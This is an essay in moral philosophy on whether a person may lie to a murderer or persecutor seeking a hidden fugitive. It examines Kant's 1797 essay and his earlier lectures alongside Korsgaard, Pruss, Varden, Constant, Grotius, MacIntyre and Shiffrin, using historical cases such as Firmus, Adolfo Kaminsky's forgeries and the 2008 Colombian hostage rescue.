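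Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, says that silence would be harmless and effective if the householder could choose it. In his reading, Kant ignores silence because the pursuer is threatening to kill the householder unless she says yes or no. But this overstates how effective silence would be when the pursuer is asking about one particular house. Augustine wrote more than 1,600 years ago that if someone asks whether a man is in a certain place, keeping quiet or saying "I will not tell you" is like pointing at the place with a finger. He advised saying instead, "I know where he is, but I will never show." The questioner might then leave the house alone and start pressuring the person who knows.

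Augustine's model was Firmus, a bishop of Thagaste, the North African town where Augustine was born. When the emperors were still pagan, one of them sent officers to find a man Firmus was hiding. Firmus told them that he could neither lie nor betray anyone, and he did not give way when they tortured him. They took him before the emperor, who admired his conduct so much that he pardoned the fugitive.

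Firmus was very brave, and his refusal protected the fugitive for as long as he held out, because it revealed only that he knew the hiding place. It also meant that he was the one who suffered. But people remember the story partly because it ended well. Another emperor might have killed him and kept looking, and many brave people break under torture. The householder is also in a worse position than Firmus, because the men are already standing above the cellar. If she says she knows where the man is but won't tell them, they will probably search downstairs before resorting to torture.

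She should get the fugitive out if she can. If the house has a back door and someone can warn him while she keeps the men talking, she doesn't need to lie. She might also persuade them to give up. Timmermann recounts a German children's story of 1792 in which a captain storms into a house, sword in hand, looking for a servant he thinks has stolen his dog. The servant is in a locked wardrobe. The householder changes the captain's mind and nobody gets hurt. Persuasion is worth trying on an angry man who has made a mistake, though less so on men who have come to carry out a planned killing.

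Force is another possible alternative to lying. The writer Samuel Johnson thought it right to lie to a murderer who asks which way his victim went. In *Lying and Equivocation*, a note to his autobiography, the Victorian churchman Newman doubted that Johnson would have done so. He thought Johnson would first have knocked the man down and called for the police. If he had lost the fight, Newman expected, he would have let himself be killed rather than lie or give the information. This is decent advice for a large man facing one murderer with police nearby, but the householder faces several armed men, who may be the police. It is also odd to treat hitting a man as milder than lying to him. An honest alternative should count against lying only if it has a fair chance of success and does no more harm than the lie would.

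Newman was more willing to accept evasion, including misleading truths. His example is Athanasius, the bishop of Alexandria, who was fleeing up the Nile from the emperor Julian's men. When they gained on him, he turned his boat round and sailed straight towards them. They asked whether anyone had seen Athanasius. On his orders his companions answered, "Yes, he is close to you," and the pursuers hurried on. Newman would not allow plays on words, though some Catholic authorities did, and he thought evasion risky for clever people, who can easily go too far.

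Evasion is also hard for people who aren't clever or who are terrified. Yudkowsky says his habit of never stating a literal falsehood depends on being very quick with words, and he has never urged it on anyone else. Athanasius needed a true sentence that would mislead his pursuers, and he needed them not to ask "Where, exactly?" If the householder has an equally good sentence ready, she should use it. If her remark about the river is likely to bring a second question that she can't answer, she is risking the fugitive's life to avoid telling a lie.

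### Kant's promise to the king

Kant had more time to choose his words. In 1793 he published *Religion within the Bounds of Bare Reason*. The censors in Berlin had banned part of it, so he had taken it to the philosophy faculty at Jena, which approved it. On 1 October 1794 King Frederick William II had his minister Wöllner write to Kant, threatening "unpleasant measures" if he wrote anything more of the kind. Kant was 70, and his friends feared he would lose his university post.

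In a draft dated 12 October, Kant replied that, "as Your Majesty's loyal subject", he thought it safest to give up all public lectures and publications on religion, and promised to do so. The king died in November 1797. In 1798 Kant published on religion again and printed a version of his letter. He explained that he had chosen the phrase about being a loyal subject very carefully, so that he would give up his freedom only during this king's lifetime.

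Most commentators have accepted that the phrase did what Kant wanted. Alasdair MacIntyre thought Kant had misled the censors without lying. Bernard Williams agreed about the facts but complained that Kant "fetishizes assertion". Sorensen and Proops, in *Kant and the King*, argue that Kant made a lying promise. If a man says "I bet you, as a loyal German, that Germany will win more medals than France", he still has to pay up if he turns out to be French. They say "as Your Majesty's loyal subject" is likewise a remark about the speaker and doesn't limit what he promises. Kant also believed that promises outlive the people who receive them. He thought a child of eight or nine could see that a poor man must return money left in his care, even after its owner has died and the heirs don't need it.

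Their point about the phrase is persuasive, although it rests on the draft. The letter Kant sent may have been destroyed in the Second World War, and the version he printed is worded more loosely. But Sorensen and Proops also say that the promise was a lying one even if Kant imagined that his phrase made it sincere. On the traditional definition, a lie depends on what the speaker believes. If Kant thought he was promising silence for one reign, and meant to keep that promise, he deceived the king without lying to him. Or he may have thought of the loophole only after the king died, in which case he promised honestly in 1794 and broke his word in 1798.

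Kant still had other options. The king was threatening his post and his comfort, and nobody's life depended on his reply. He could have refused, or openly offered to keep quiet only for the rest of the reign. Sorensen and Proops suspect that the ministers would have pressed him about any vague wording, so the ministers might well have rejected an openly limited promise too. Kant would then have had to choose between his job and his freedom to publish, which would have been hard but would not have required him to be dishonest.

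### Deception that nobody asked for

The king had written to Kant first, but people who forge papers or trick a prison into releasing someone are not answering anybody. Doing nothing would give nothing away, so they can't argue that silence would betray the person they want to help. They have to justify the deception by the wrong the adversary is already doing and the lack of any other way to stop it.

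Adolfo Kaminsky, a teenager who had learned about dyes in a dry cleaner's shop, forged identity papers in occupied Paris for Jews whom the authorities meant to deport. His work resembles the householder's case because a forged card is also a forced answer, though one prepared in advance. Its owner shows it when a policeman demands to know who he is, and he will be arrested if he refuses. It would be strange to allow a man to give a false name at the checkpoint but forbid him to carry the card he needs to be believed.

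In July 2008 Colombian soldiers freed 15 hostages from the FARC guerrillas, including the politician Ingrid Betancourt, without firing a shot. They posed as aid workers, flew in on a white helicopter, and persuaded the guards to hand the captives over for transfer to another camp. The government had good reason to avoid force, because guerrillas had shot hostages in 2003 when troops approached. Negotiation still offered some hope, since it had freed a few captives earlier in 2008, but Betancourt had been held for six years. One soldier also wore a Red Cross emblem, for which the president later apologised. This endangered real aid workers, who depend on armed groups trusting the emblem.

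Pace's condition of having no control over a powerful, immoral force "except via deception" covers Kaminsky's cards and fits the Colombian rescue fairly well. It would also cover tricking officials into releasing a friend whom a corrupt government had jailed. But people can easily persuade themselves that it applies to them. In *To Consentius, Against Lying*, Augustine wrote against Catholics who pretended to be Priscillianists in order to find the real ones. The Priscillianists were a sect who thought it right to hide their beliefs by lying, even under oath. The infiltrators could have said that deception was their only way to reach wicked people, but not that the Priscillianists had power over them. The Priscillianists had reason to fear the authorities, since an emperor had put their founder to death in 385.

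Someone who starts a deception should also have to look harder for an alternative than someone answering a threat. The householder has seconds to answer one question, while a person planning a rescue has weeks to try lawyers, petitions, publicity or a straightforward escape. The planner also chooses how many people to deceive, and many of them may be clerks and drivers who have done nothing wrong.

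### Whether the lie will work

"Control" implies that the deception has some chance of succeeding. A lie that the men will certainly see through gives the householder no control over them, so she could not justify it by the need to save the fugitive's life. Timmermann quotes the eighteenth-century theologian Johann David Michaelis, who gave the opposite advice: "Tell the truth. He will think it a lie!" Few people would stake a friend's life on that, but Michaelis was right that a pursuer may not believe what he hears.

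The lie has to offer the fugitive a better chance than anything honest would, but it doesn't have to be likely to work. If the men are sure to search after a refusal, but would search only four times in five after a "no", the lie gives him a one-in-five chance he would not otherwise have. She must also consider what happens if it fails. If the men shoot the children of people who lie to them, one chance in five may not be enough to justify the lie.

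In Sartre's "The Wall" (1939), Pablo Ibbieta is a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War who has been condemned to death. His captors offer him his life if he tells them where his comrade Ramón Gris is. Ibbieta believes that Gris is staying with cousins outside the town, and he has decided not to say so. To make fools of the officers, he lies and says that Gris is hiding in the cemetery, in a vault or in the gravediggers' hut. But Gris has quarrelled with his cousins and moved to the cemetery. The soldiers find him in the hut and kill him. Ibbieta, whom they have spared for the time being, laughs until he cries.

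Ibbieta was extremely unlucky, and bad luck alone doesn't make a lie wrong, but he had no need to tell this one. The officers had asked him where Gris was, so they could learn from his silence only that he might know. Silence had protected Gris until then and would have continued to. His lie could at most waste an hour of the officers' time, and as a joke he sent armed men to a real place where somebody might be hiding.

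## Kant's ban on lying under threat and the Kantian case for an exception

Kant did not always forbid people to lie under threat. In lectures he gave between 1775 and 1781, published from his students' notebooks as *Lectures on Ethics* (1930), he said that an untruth is a lie only if the speaker has indicated to the listener that he is saying what he thinks. A man who packs his bags so that people will think he is leaving on a journey hasn't lied to them, because he never offered to tell them his plans.

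This is why Kant did not think he would be lying if he gave a false answer to a thief who had him by the throat. The thief doesn't expect the truth and, Kant adds, has no right to demand it. But if Kant had said, "I will tell you the truth," a false answer would make him a liar, even to a swindler who had deceived him first. The swindler couldn't complain, but Kant would have damaged the trust that makes human society possible.

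This does little to help the householder. Men who suspect her of hiding someone will probably ask whether she is telling the truth, and she will have to say yes if she wants them to leave.

Kant allows more in another example, where a man who knows Kant has money asks whether he is carrying any. If Kant says nothing, the man will assume he is, and if Kant says yes, the man will take the money. This time Kant accepts that "no" would be a lie, but he calls it "a weapon of defence" and permits it if silence would not protect him. He says such a lie can be justified only when someone forces a statement out of him and means to misuse it.

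The armed men asking about the cellar fit this description. Auditors questioning an embezzler don't, but he may persuade himself that they mean to misuse what he tells them, and Kant's wording leaves him some room because it requires only that the conditions "convince me" of the misuse. In the same passage, Kant warns that if necessity can excuse a lie, people may use it to justify stealing, cheating and killing, and that everyone will interpret necessity "in his own way". His conditions reduce the problem because bystanders can often see whether someone is using force, though they can't so easily see what he would do with the answer. Kant also seems reluctant to recommend the lie he has allowed. A page later he calls liars cowards and says that a stout-hearted man will not recognise a case of necessity.

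### The reply to Constant

By 1797 Kant had dropped the permission. That year Benjamin Constant complained that a "German philosopher" thought it a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether our friend was hiding in our house. Constant's translator, Carl Friedrich Cramer, named Kant in a footnote. Timmermann (2025), in the *Introduction* to his book *Kant and the Supposed Right to Lie*, says that Kant had never defended this view in print. Kant nevertheless accepted it as his own and wrote an essay to prove it. The Kant scholar H. J. Paton attributed the essay to the bad temper of a forgetful man of 73, but Timmermann thinks there is every reason to treat it as Kant's considered opinion.

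The example was already ancient when Kant used it. In the Book of Joshua, Rahab hides two Israelite spies in Jericho, tells the king's soldiers that the men left at nightfall, and sends the soldiers after them. Theologians were still discussing her in the nineteenth century because she seemed to offer a biblical case for lying. Augustine's version left room for a brave refusal to answer, but Kant's householder is forced to say yes or no, so Kant can't be defended by saying that she could keep quiet. Kant held that nobody has to volunteer information, but that anyone who must speak must speak truthfully. He did not say, as Thomas De Quincey later claimed, that a good man must point out the victim's hiding place.

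In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), Kant starts from the claim that we owe everyone truthfulness in statements we cannot avoid making, however much harm results. Constant had said that we owe the truth only to someone with a right to it. Kant replies that truth is not a possession that one person can have a right to and another not. He concedes that the householder would not wrong the murderer by lying, since the murderer is unjustly forcing her to speak.

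Kant says the householder would instead wrong mankind, because she would, as far as she could, make people's declarations less credible, and all rights founded on contract depend on them. This is a weak premise for her case. Courts refuse to enforce promises made at gunpoint, and people still rely on contracts. Her neighbours are unlikely to hold a lie to killers against her when she sells them a cow. Timmermann calls the argument "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a pamphlet that Michaelis published in 1750.

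Kant might answer that his argument is about principle, not the effects of one lie. He says the liar does wrong "formally", by breaking a rule that justice requires everyone to keep, even if she injures no particular person. But a rule can contain a narrow exception and still be a rule. The law against killing allows self-defence, and people don't conclude that their lives have no legal protection.

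Kant then argues that the liar must answer for the consequences. Suppose the householder says that her friend is out, not knowing that he has slipped away, and the murderer meets him in the street and kills him. Kant thinks a court could hold her responsible for the death, because if she had told the truth, neighbours might have caught the murderer while he was searching the house. If she tells the truth and the murderer finds his victim, the court can find no fault with her.

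Kant seems to get responsibility backwards. The truthful householder can foresee the death, whereas the liar in his story could not. Kant argues that the truth does its harm by accident, since the householder was not free to say anything else. But she lacked that freedom only if the duty to be truthful has no exceptions, which is what he was trying to prove. If there is an exception, she chose to tell the murderer where her friend was, and she is responsible for that choice too.

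Finally, Kant says that if someone is asked whether he will speak the truth and wants to consider possible exceptions first, he is already a potential liar. The householder is a potential liar to murderers, but it doesn't follow that she is one to her doctor or her bank.

Kant's reasons for condemning lies changed between his lectures and the 1797 essay. In the 1770s he thought lying broke a tacit agreement by which people exchange information, which could exclude thieves. By the 1790s, Timmermann says, truthfulness had become a duty that speakers owe to themselves, so the listener's wickedness doesn't remove it. Timmermann (2025) reports in *Kant's Duties of Truthfulness*, another chapter of his book, that Kant's later publications reject the distinction between innocent untruths and lies. Readers who dislike the 1797 essay often turn back to the lectures. Because Kant's view changed, the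 lectures don't show what he meant late in life, but they can still contain a better argument than the one he ended with.

### Korsgaard's exception

Korsgaard tries to show that Kant's own principles leave room for the lie. She starts with his Formula of Universal Law, which requires people to act only on maxims (roughly, personal policies) that they could will everyone to follow. On her reading, a maxim fails this test if it would no longer achieve its purpose if everyone followed it. For example, if everyone who needed money falsely promised to repay loans, lenders would stop believing the promises and nobody would get the money.

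Most lies fail Kant's universal law test because nobody would believe them if everyone told them in the same situation, but Korsgaard thinks that a lie to a disguised murderer passes. The murderer asks his question as an innocent caller might and assumes that the householder doesn't know he is a murderer. He would therefore expect the truth even if everyone always lied to people they knew to be murderers. A caller can be in disguise without saying anything false. People who knock and ask for someone usually have an ordinary reason, and Korsgaard counts it as deception if the murderer relies on that.

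Korsgaard gets the same result from Kant's publicity criterion, which asks whether announcing a policy in advance would defeat it. The householder could announce in the newspaper that she lies to murderers, and the disguised murderer would still think the policy didn't apply to him. But she shouldn't announce that she will always say the opposite of the truth, because a murderer could then work out where his victim was. Korsgaard suggests she announce that she will say whatever is needed to hide the victim's location.

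Kant's Formula of Humanity is stricter. It forbids treating anyone merely as a means, and Korsgaard takes this to rule out acts to which the other person could not possibly agree. A person can agree to something only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it. Suppose someone borrows money with a false promise to repay it, and the lender sees through the promise but would like him to have the money anyway. She can give him the money as a gift, but she can't accept his promise as a promise, because a false promise works only on someone who doesn't know it is false. A liar treats another person's reason as a machine to operate. By this standard every lie is wrong, including the householder's.

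Korsgaard concludes that the householder may lie. She borrows from John Rawls the distinction between a theory for a world where people behave justly and a theory for the world where some of them don't. The Formula of Humanity describes how people should treat each other in the just world. A person may treat it as a goal to work towards when living up to it now would make them a "tool of evil", but the Formula of Universal Law still sets a minimum that nobody may go below. Kant reasoned in much the same way about war. He wanted permanent peace, but he didn't tell nations under attack to disarm, and he proposed rules for fighting that would keep peace possible.

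The murderer is relying on the householder's honesty to lead him to the man in the cellar. Korsgaard says the householder owes it to herself not to let him use her honesty that way, and that she also has a duty to help the man. Once the lie is permitted, these duties give her reason to tell it, and a person of good character will. But the law has no right to punish her if she can't bring herself to lie.

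This is a better reason for an exception than "the consequences would be very bad". As Korsgaard says, that reason leaves people to decide for themselves how bad is bad enough, and if very bad consequences justify a lie, it is hard to say why fairly bad ones don't. The exception she allows depends on the adversary's methods rather than his aims, so a person can't claim it merely because he has decided that his questioners have bad aims.

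Methods can also be a poor guide. In one of Korsgaard's examples, a philanthropist pretends to conduct a survey to find people who qualify for his money. A woman who doesn't qualify realises what he is doing and could get the money by lying. Because he thinks she doesn't know he is deceiving her, her lie would work even if everyone told it. Korsgaard accepts that her argument cannot show this lie to be impermissible. She says only that neither self-respect nor the duty to help others gives the woman any reason to tell it, and that it would be better for the woman to tell the philanthropist she has seen through him.

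The same argument has the uncomfortable implication that a burglar who recognises a detective posing as a buyer would be permitted to lie to him. The detective's good purpose has to matter at some point, and Korsgaard considers it only when asking whether there is a positive reason to lie. Someone looking for permission to lie may stop before asking that question.

### If the murderer doesn't hide his purpose

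The householder's visitors are carrying guns and have said what they want. Timmermann objects that the permission to lie should not depend on whether the murderer is deceitful. In the traditional versions of the story, the murderer arrives with a drawn sword, and it would be strange if the householder could lie to a murderer who hid his intentions but had to be truthful with one who was open about them.

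Korsgaard discusses this case only in a note. She says that if the murderer announces his purpose, the householder should refuse to answer, whether or not the victim is inside, but may lie if he then forces an answer. The refusal is a form of Glomarization and has the weaknesses already described. Pruss (2001), in *Lying, Deception and Kant*, says that Korsgaard's account forbids lying to the Gestapo about Jews hidden in the house, because everyone knew what the Gestapo wanted. He overlooks the second half of her note, which would allow the lie once the Gestapo had forced an answer.

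Korsgaard's theory still has a gap. She says that nobody may ever go below the minimum set by the Formula of Universal Law, yet if everyone lied to openly murderous men, the men would stop believing anyone. Whether a lie passes her test depends on its purpose. If everyone lied, a lie meant to convince the men that the cellar is empty would fail, but one meant only to keep the house from standing out would still work. Korsgaard partly says this herself when she suggests promising to say whatever hides the truth. Most forced answers can pass her test in this way.

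This also helps against a more technical objection. In *Kantian Maxims and Lying* (2000), Pruss argues that even the disguised murderer would see through the lie if everyone acted on the householder's maxim. He takes that maxim to be "lie to murderers", not "lie to people you believe are murderers". If the first were a law of nature, people would lie to every murderer, including those they had failed to recognise. The murderer would know this, and he would know he was a murderer, so he would expect a lie however good his disguise.

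Pruss has some good reasons for reading maxims this way. A person who wants to learn from the wise wants to learn from people who really are wise, not from anyone she thinks is wise. A friend who wanted to help her would point out her mistakes. Likewise, the householder would want to know if her caller was actually a worried brother. But Pruss's law of nature requires people to lie to murderers they have never suspected, which no one could do on purpose. Even in that world, if the policy were to say whatever hides the victim, the murderer would hear "no" at every house and learn nothing.

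Pruss imagines a drug that cures one unpleasant disease but kills patients who have another, and doctors often confuse the two. It is right to give the drug to a patient who is known to have the first disease. But if every doctor gave it whenever he thought he knew, the deaths might outweigh the cures. Pruss concludes that the maxim shouldn't include the doctor's beliefs. A medical authority writing rules for doctors, however, would have to account for mistaken diagnoses. Similarly, "lie to murderers" may be a sound maxim, but people who followed the rule "lie to anyone you take for a murderer" could do a lot of damage. Kant's worry that everyone will interpret necessity for himself is about the second kind of rule.

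Pruss also thinks that Kantians misidentify what is wrong with lying. A woman running from a killer drops her handkerchief on the left-hand road and takes the right. Another, hiding from a man with a shotgun, props her hat on a stick a yard away. Both women deceive, and most people think they do nothing wrong. Pruss argues that either of Kant's formulas would nonetheless condemn their deceptions as firmly as it condemns a lie. He thinks a lie is worse because the liar asks for trust while betraying it, whereas the killer who follows the handkerchief trusts only his own inference.

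He is right that a lie usually involves this extra wrong. But armed men who threaten to shoot a householder unless she answers may not be trusting her in a way she could betray, since they know they have given her good reason to mislead them. The young Kant made this point about a thief who has him by the throat, and it seems better here than his 1797 argument. If the householder adds "I swear it's the truth", she does ask for trust, but only because the men won't accept a simple "no".

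### Kant as a lawyer

Varden (2010), in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door*, defends the 1797 essay by reading it as a discussion of what courts should do. Kant says in a footnote that he is discussing a duty of right, which law can enforce, and not an ethical duty. In the *Doctrine of Right*, his book on law from the same year, he allows people to tell others untruths, because the listener can choose not to believe them. A lie wrongs a particular person only in special cases, such as slander or fraud in a contract. So the murderer has no legal complaint if the householder lies to him, and he wrongs her by forcing her to speak.

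This reading makes Kant's point about consequences less bizarre. If someone lies to a stranger who asks for directions, and the stranger is robbed in the dangerous street he was sent to, the liar is partly responsible. Varden thinks Kant applies the same rule to a householder who decides on her own to lie for a fugitive in her house. The fugitive might have been counting on her to tell the truth while he climbed out of a window. If the two had agreed on the lie and he then ran into the street anyway, the risk would be his. That gives anyone hiding a fugitive a good reason to agree on the story with him in advance. Varden also thinks the law may not force a frightened householder to lie, which is reasonable, and Korsgaard accepts it.

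The murderer might also be an official. Varden holds that lying to a public authority is a punishable wrong, because the authority represents everyone. But she denies that a Nazi officer represented a public authority. Kant used the word "barbarism" for power without law or freedom, and she argues that the Nazi regime came to fit that description, so nobody owed its officers the truth. This test is more useful than asking whether officials are wicked, because other people can check whether a state has stripped a whole group of its rights. For example, Germany published its law taking citizenship from Jews in 1935. The test doesn't excuse someone who lies to a tax inspector merely because they think the inspector is unfair.

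It doesn't help Kant as much. Timmermann points out that a lie that breaches a legal duty is still impermissible, and that the same footnote says untruthfulness also breaches a duty to oneself. Sánchez Polo (2026), reviewing Timmermann's book in *Between formal wrongs and fatal truths*, reports that Timmermann thinks Kant would let courts punish the benevolent liar only if someone came to harm. Most householders who lied would then escape punishment, but that doesn't make their lies permissible. Nisenbaum (2025), in *Getting at the Root of Evil*, adds that Kant worries about the liar undermining the legal order and ignores that the murderer is attacking it.

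Nisenbaum prefers the 1798 answer of Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a younger German philosopher. Fichte's householder tells the pursuer that she owes him no answer, urges him to give up his plan, and says she will defend his victim with her life. Fichte thought that philosophers who saw no alternative to lying were really afraid for themselves. Nisenbaum admits that this can look hopelessly naive when the pursuers are Nazis, and mainly defends Fichte's idea that people do evil because they fail to reflect. That may be true of some people, but a patrol with orders to search the house is unlikely to start reflecting in time, and a woman who defends her cellar against several armed men will probably die along with the fugitive. Fichte also avoids Kant's question, since his householder is free to refuse an answer.

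### When the falsehood is what the adversary wants

Most of these arguments concern an adversary who wants the truth. If the men instead order the householder to sign a false statement that the fugitive attacked them first, the argument about becoming a tool of evil becomes a reason not to lie. They want her signature because a magistrate will think she is honest. If she signs, she lets them use her reputation for honesty, which she could protect only by refusing.

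Kant's premise that lies weaken the credit of declarations on which other people's rights depend failed when she was lying to murderers, but it is much stronger here. A signed statement to a magistrate is such a declaration, and courts could not rely on these statements if witnesses signed whatever armed men put in front of them. Kant's rule that liars must answer for the consequences is also fairer here, because she can foresee what the paper may do to the fugitive without imagining a freak coincidence. The magistrate hasn't threatened or deceived her, so Korsgaard's permission to resist force and fraud gives her no right to deceive him. She may still have an excuse, because few people could refuse with a gun at their heads.

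Kant's early definition of lying does leave room for statements made on demand that mislead nobody. A Jew in Fez who recited the formula of conversion to officials who knew he didn't mean it had hardly given them the impression that he was speaking his mind. The practice could also still work if everyone adopted it, since persecutors who want only a show of submission can get one from people they don't believe.

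The Colombian soldiers who tricked the FARC into releasing its hostages were not answering a question, so the one exception Kant allowed in his lectures does not cover them. Korsgaard goes further and says that people may respond to force with lies when they can't respond with force. Her exception covers deceiving the guards, who were holding captives at gunpoint, but not using the Red Cross emblem, because that put aid workers at risk who had not used force on anyone.

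## Whether an aggressor loses the claim to be told the truth

Constant thought the duty of truthfulness had never covered the householder's answer to the murderer, so her lie wasn't an exception to it. In his exchange with Kant, he argues that a duty always corresponds to somebody else's right, so where there are no rights there are no duties. We therefore owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. The murderer wants such a truth, so the householder doesn't owe it to him.

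Constant meant this to rescue the rule against lying. He thought society would collapse if people applied the rule without limits or abandoned it. He had no patience with people who conclude from a principle's terrible results that principles weren't made for the real world. He thought that conclusion left everything to arbitrary judgement. He said his definition removed all arbitrariness and uncertainty.

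Benjamin Constant argued that no one has a right to a truth that harms others. Taken literally, this means courts have no right to much of the evidence they hear, since a witness who truthfully identifies a burglar harms the burglar. Constant presumably meant wrongful harm, but then each speaker has to decide which harms are wrongful. His principle also doesn't require the listener to be wicked. If a fugitive's mother asks where he is while killers are following her, telling her would lead them to him, so she has no right to the truth.

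Constant also confuses a right to be told something with a right not to be lied to about it. A nosy neighbour has no right to know what is in a householder's cellar. But if she falsely tells him it is full of coal, he has a complaint he wouldn't have if she had told him to mind his own business. The murderer has no right to an answer, so the householder may refuse him one, but Constant needs a further reason why she may lie to him.

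The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had offered a reason in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). He thought that people who talk to each other tacitly agree to respect each other's freedom of judgement, and that a false statement is a blameworthy lie only if it violates that right while the listener still has it. In his view, an enemy in war doesn't have it, and neither does someone whose crime the speaker can prevent only by a falsehood. Writers in this line used the Latin word *falsiloquium* for an untrue statement and kept *mendacium* for a blameworthy lie. Timmermann notes that Kant's early lectures allowed for the same distinction.

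Grotius allows false statements to an enemy but not false promises, because a promise gives the enemy a new right. He also forbids swearing falsely to an enemy, because an oath also involves God, who has done nothing to forfeit the truth. But he allows falsehoods to other people too, most of whom have attacked no one, including small children, the insane, a sick friend in need of comfort, and subjects whose ruler deceives them for their own good.

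The main danger of making truthfulness depend on the listener's rights is that people can deny their neighbours the right to the truth just because they fear them. MacIntyre (1994), in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers*, mentions that societies have often allowed people to lie to protect their households from persecutors, witches and foreign tax collectors. Villagers who feared a witch thought she could kill their children and cattle, so they could sincerely say that she was a powerful aggressor with no right to the truth. In reality she was often a poor old woman. Grotius's rule is safer in a declared war, because anyone can find out who the enemy is.

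### Some lies or none

MacIntyre puts the defenders of just lies in a tradition that goes back to Plato, whose Socrates says in the *Republic* that lies can be useful against enemies. Clement of Alexandria, an early Christian theologian, thought Christians could say untrue things to protect their community from persecutors. John Milton and the Anglican bishop Jeremy Taylor held similar views. Some of these writers said that a few lies were permissible, and others that an untruth told for a just reason was not a lie. According to Newman, they all agreed that a just reason is "extreme, rare, great, or at least special". But "special" is a much weaker condition than "extreme", and most people who want to lie could persuade themselves that their reason is special.

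Samuel Johnson told Boswell in 1784 that a person may lie to a murderer because of "a previous obligation not to betray a man to a murderer". Grotius had allowed lying to a sick man to avoid alarming him, but Johnson rejected this on the grounds that "You have no business with consequences".

MacIntyre asks what makes one of Johnson's obligations outrank another, if not the consequences. Johnson also said that truthfulness matters because life is more comfortable when people can rely on each other. If truthfulness is a means to comfort, it seems fair to ask whether an occasional lie would make life more comfortable. John Stuart Mill accepted this reasoning and used the greatest happiness of the greatest number to decide which rules have exceptions.

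Johnson has a better answer than MacIntyre gives him credit for. A householder who tells the murderer where to go takes part in the killing, but a doctor who tells a patient that he is dying isn't helping anyone do wrong, however badly the patient reacts. Johnson can therefore treat the cases differently without calculating how much happiness would result in each.

The opposing tradition allows no lies at all. MacIntyre traces it from Aristotle through Augustine, Aquinas and Pascal to Kant. Its members think that a liar offends against truth, whether or not she also damages trust. MacIntyre supports them with an argument from the philosophy of language. To assert something is to put it forward as true, and everyone who learns to speak learns this rule. A liar breaks the rule while relying on everyone else to follow it.

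The two traditions can therefore disagree even about a falsehood that fools nobody. When a Jew in Fez recited the formula of conversion to officials who knew he didn't mean it, he did little damage to anyone's trust. But Aquinas thought it wrong to assert a falsehood even when the speaker doesn't mean to deceive.

A contemporary essay in Public Discourse, an online journal of the Witherspoon Institute, an American research centre, defends the absolute ban on lying. It argues that lying divides a person's inner self from her outer self and stops people from revealing themselves to each other, as every community needs them to do. On this view, no greater good could justify that damage. The essay also rejects the definition of lying as *unjustified* false assertion. That is sensible, because "never tell an unjustified lie" would give the householder no guidance. But it is hard to see what community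 she has with men who have come to kill her guest, or why preserving it should matter more than preserving his life, since he can have no community with anyone if he is dead.

### MacIntyre's single rule

In talks with various groups of Americans, MacIntyre found that nearly everyone stated the rule in the same form. They said "Never tell a lie" firmly, then dropped their voices for "except when" and gave a list of exceptions that ended in "etc." He wanted a rule that didn't leave its exceptions open-ended.

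MacIntyre accepts Kant's demand that moral principles never require incompatible things. If one principle forbade lying and another required saving the innocent, the householder would have to choose between them. MacIntyre can't find any standard for weighing truthfulness against a life, and suspects that people who claim to weigh them are choosing arbitrarily. He thinks the best solution would be a single principle that forbids nearly all lies but requires the householder's.

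MacIntyre starts from a case he is more certain about than he is about any theory. During the German occupation of the Netherlands, a housewife took in her Jewish neighbour's child and promised to be a parent to the child, just before the neighbour was arrested and sent to a death camp. When a Nazi official asked her whether all the children in the house were hers, she lied. MacIntyre cannot avoid judging that she would have failed in her duty to the child if she had done anything else.

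To explain this, he asks why people who live and work together need truthfulness. They need others to tell them their faults, to be able to criticise the way they live together, and to be protected from their own fantasies. A lie corrupts relationships that depend on these things. An aggressor attacks such relationships from outside, and someone then has a responsibility to defend them. The housewife is protecting these relationships both when she is honest with her family and when she lies to the official.

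MacIntyre's rule is to be completely truthful in all one's relationships, and to lie only to aggressors, only to protect those relationships, and only when lying is "the least harm that can afford an effective defense against aggression". A lie fails this test if it wouldn't fool the official or if something less harmful would work. MacIntyre applies the same conditions to violence. If killing the official had been the only effective way to protect the child, the housewife would have had a duty to kill him. But the Germans would have taken revenge on the whole community, including the children, while a convincing lie protected the child and hurt nobody.

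MacIntyre's rule can show that an excuse for lying fails, which answers the suspicion that it merely rewords "never lie, except when...". An embezzler who lies to auditors isn't defending a truthful relationship, because he has been deceiving his employer for years. He fails the test even if the auditors are unpleasant. To justify the lie by calling them aggressors, he would also have to say which honest relationship they were attacking.

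The Dutch case is a bigger problem for MacIntyre's rule than he notices. A child living openly in the house needed a story for the grocer, the schoolteacher and the other children in the street. Dutch families often passed Jewish children off as relatives or as evacuees from bombed Rotterdam. Most of the people who heard these stories were not aggressors, and some would have helped if they had known. But the family couldn't tell who would help, and even a friendly neighbour might talk. MacIntyre's rule permits the housewife's brief lie to the official but not the story she told her neighbours for three years, without which the lie to the official would soon have failed. The rule needs to cover people through whom an aggressor would learn the truth, although that makes it much easier to abuse.

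MacIntyre also assumes that lying does less harm than force, and many people reason that if the housewife would have been justified in shooting the official, she was surely justified in lying to him. Mahon (2024) rejects this inference in *Why deception is worse than coercion*. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint knows that the robber is using her, and may find a chance to resist. Someone who gives money to a swindler who claims to be collecting for a church roof doesn't know she is being used, so she helps him do it. Mahon concludes that deception violates a person's autonomy more than coercion does, and that permission to use force never implies permission to deceive.

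But Mahon compares deception and coercion that do equal harm, and lying to the official harms him much less than shooting him would. His argument would matter more if the housewife could safely lock the official in a cupboard instead of lying to him. Even then, the victim's chance to resist would be a poor reason to prefer coercion when the victim is a man hunting a child, though it does make coercion the lesser wrong against a bank clerk.

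### Suspending truthfulness about one thing

Shiffrin also starts from the aggressor's intentions, but she thinks they affect much less of what one may say to him. In *Speech Matters* she argues that some settings suspend the usual presumption that people are telling the truth. She calls such a setting a "justified suspended context". For example, when a guest apologises for the trouble he has caused and his host says it was no trouble at all, the host is making him feel welcome, not reporting how much work the visit took.

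The murderer's plan creates another such context. Scanlon (2017), in *Thinkers, Lies, and Freedom of Speech*, quotes Shiffrin's central claim that the criminal's aim suspends the requirement of truthfulness "between the two of you with respect to that information". The words "between the two of you" exclude third parties, such as a magistrate who reads a false statement that the men made the householder sign.

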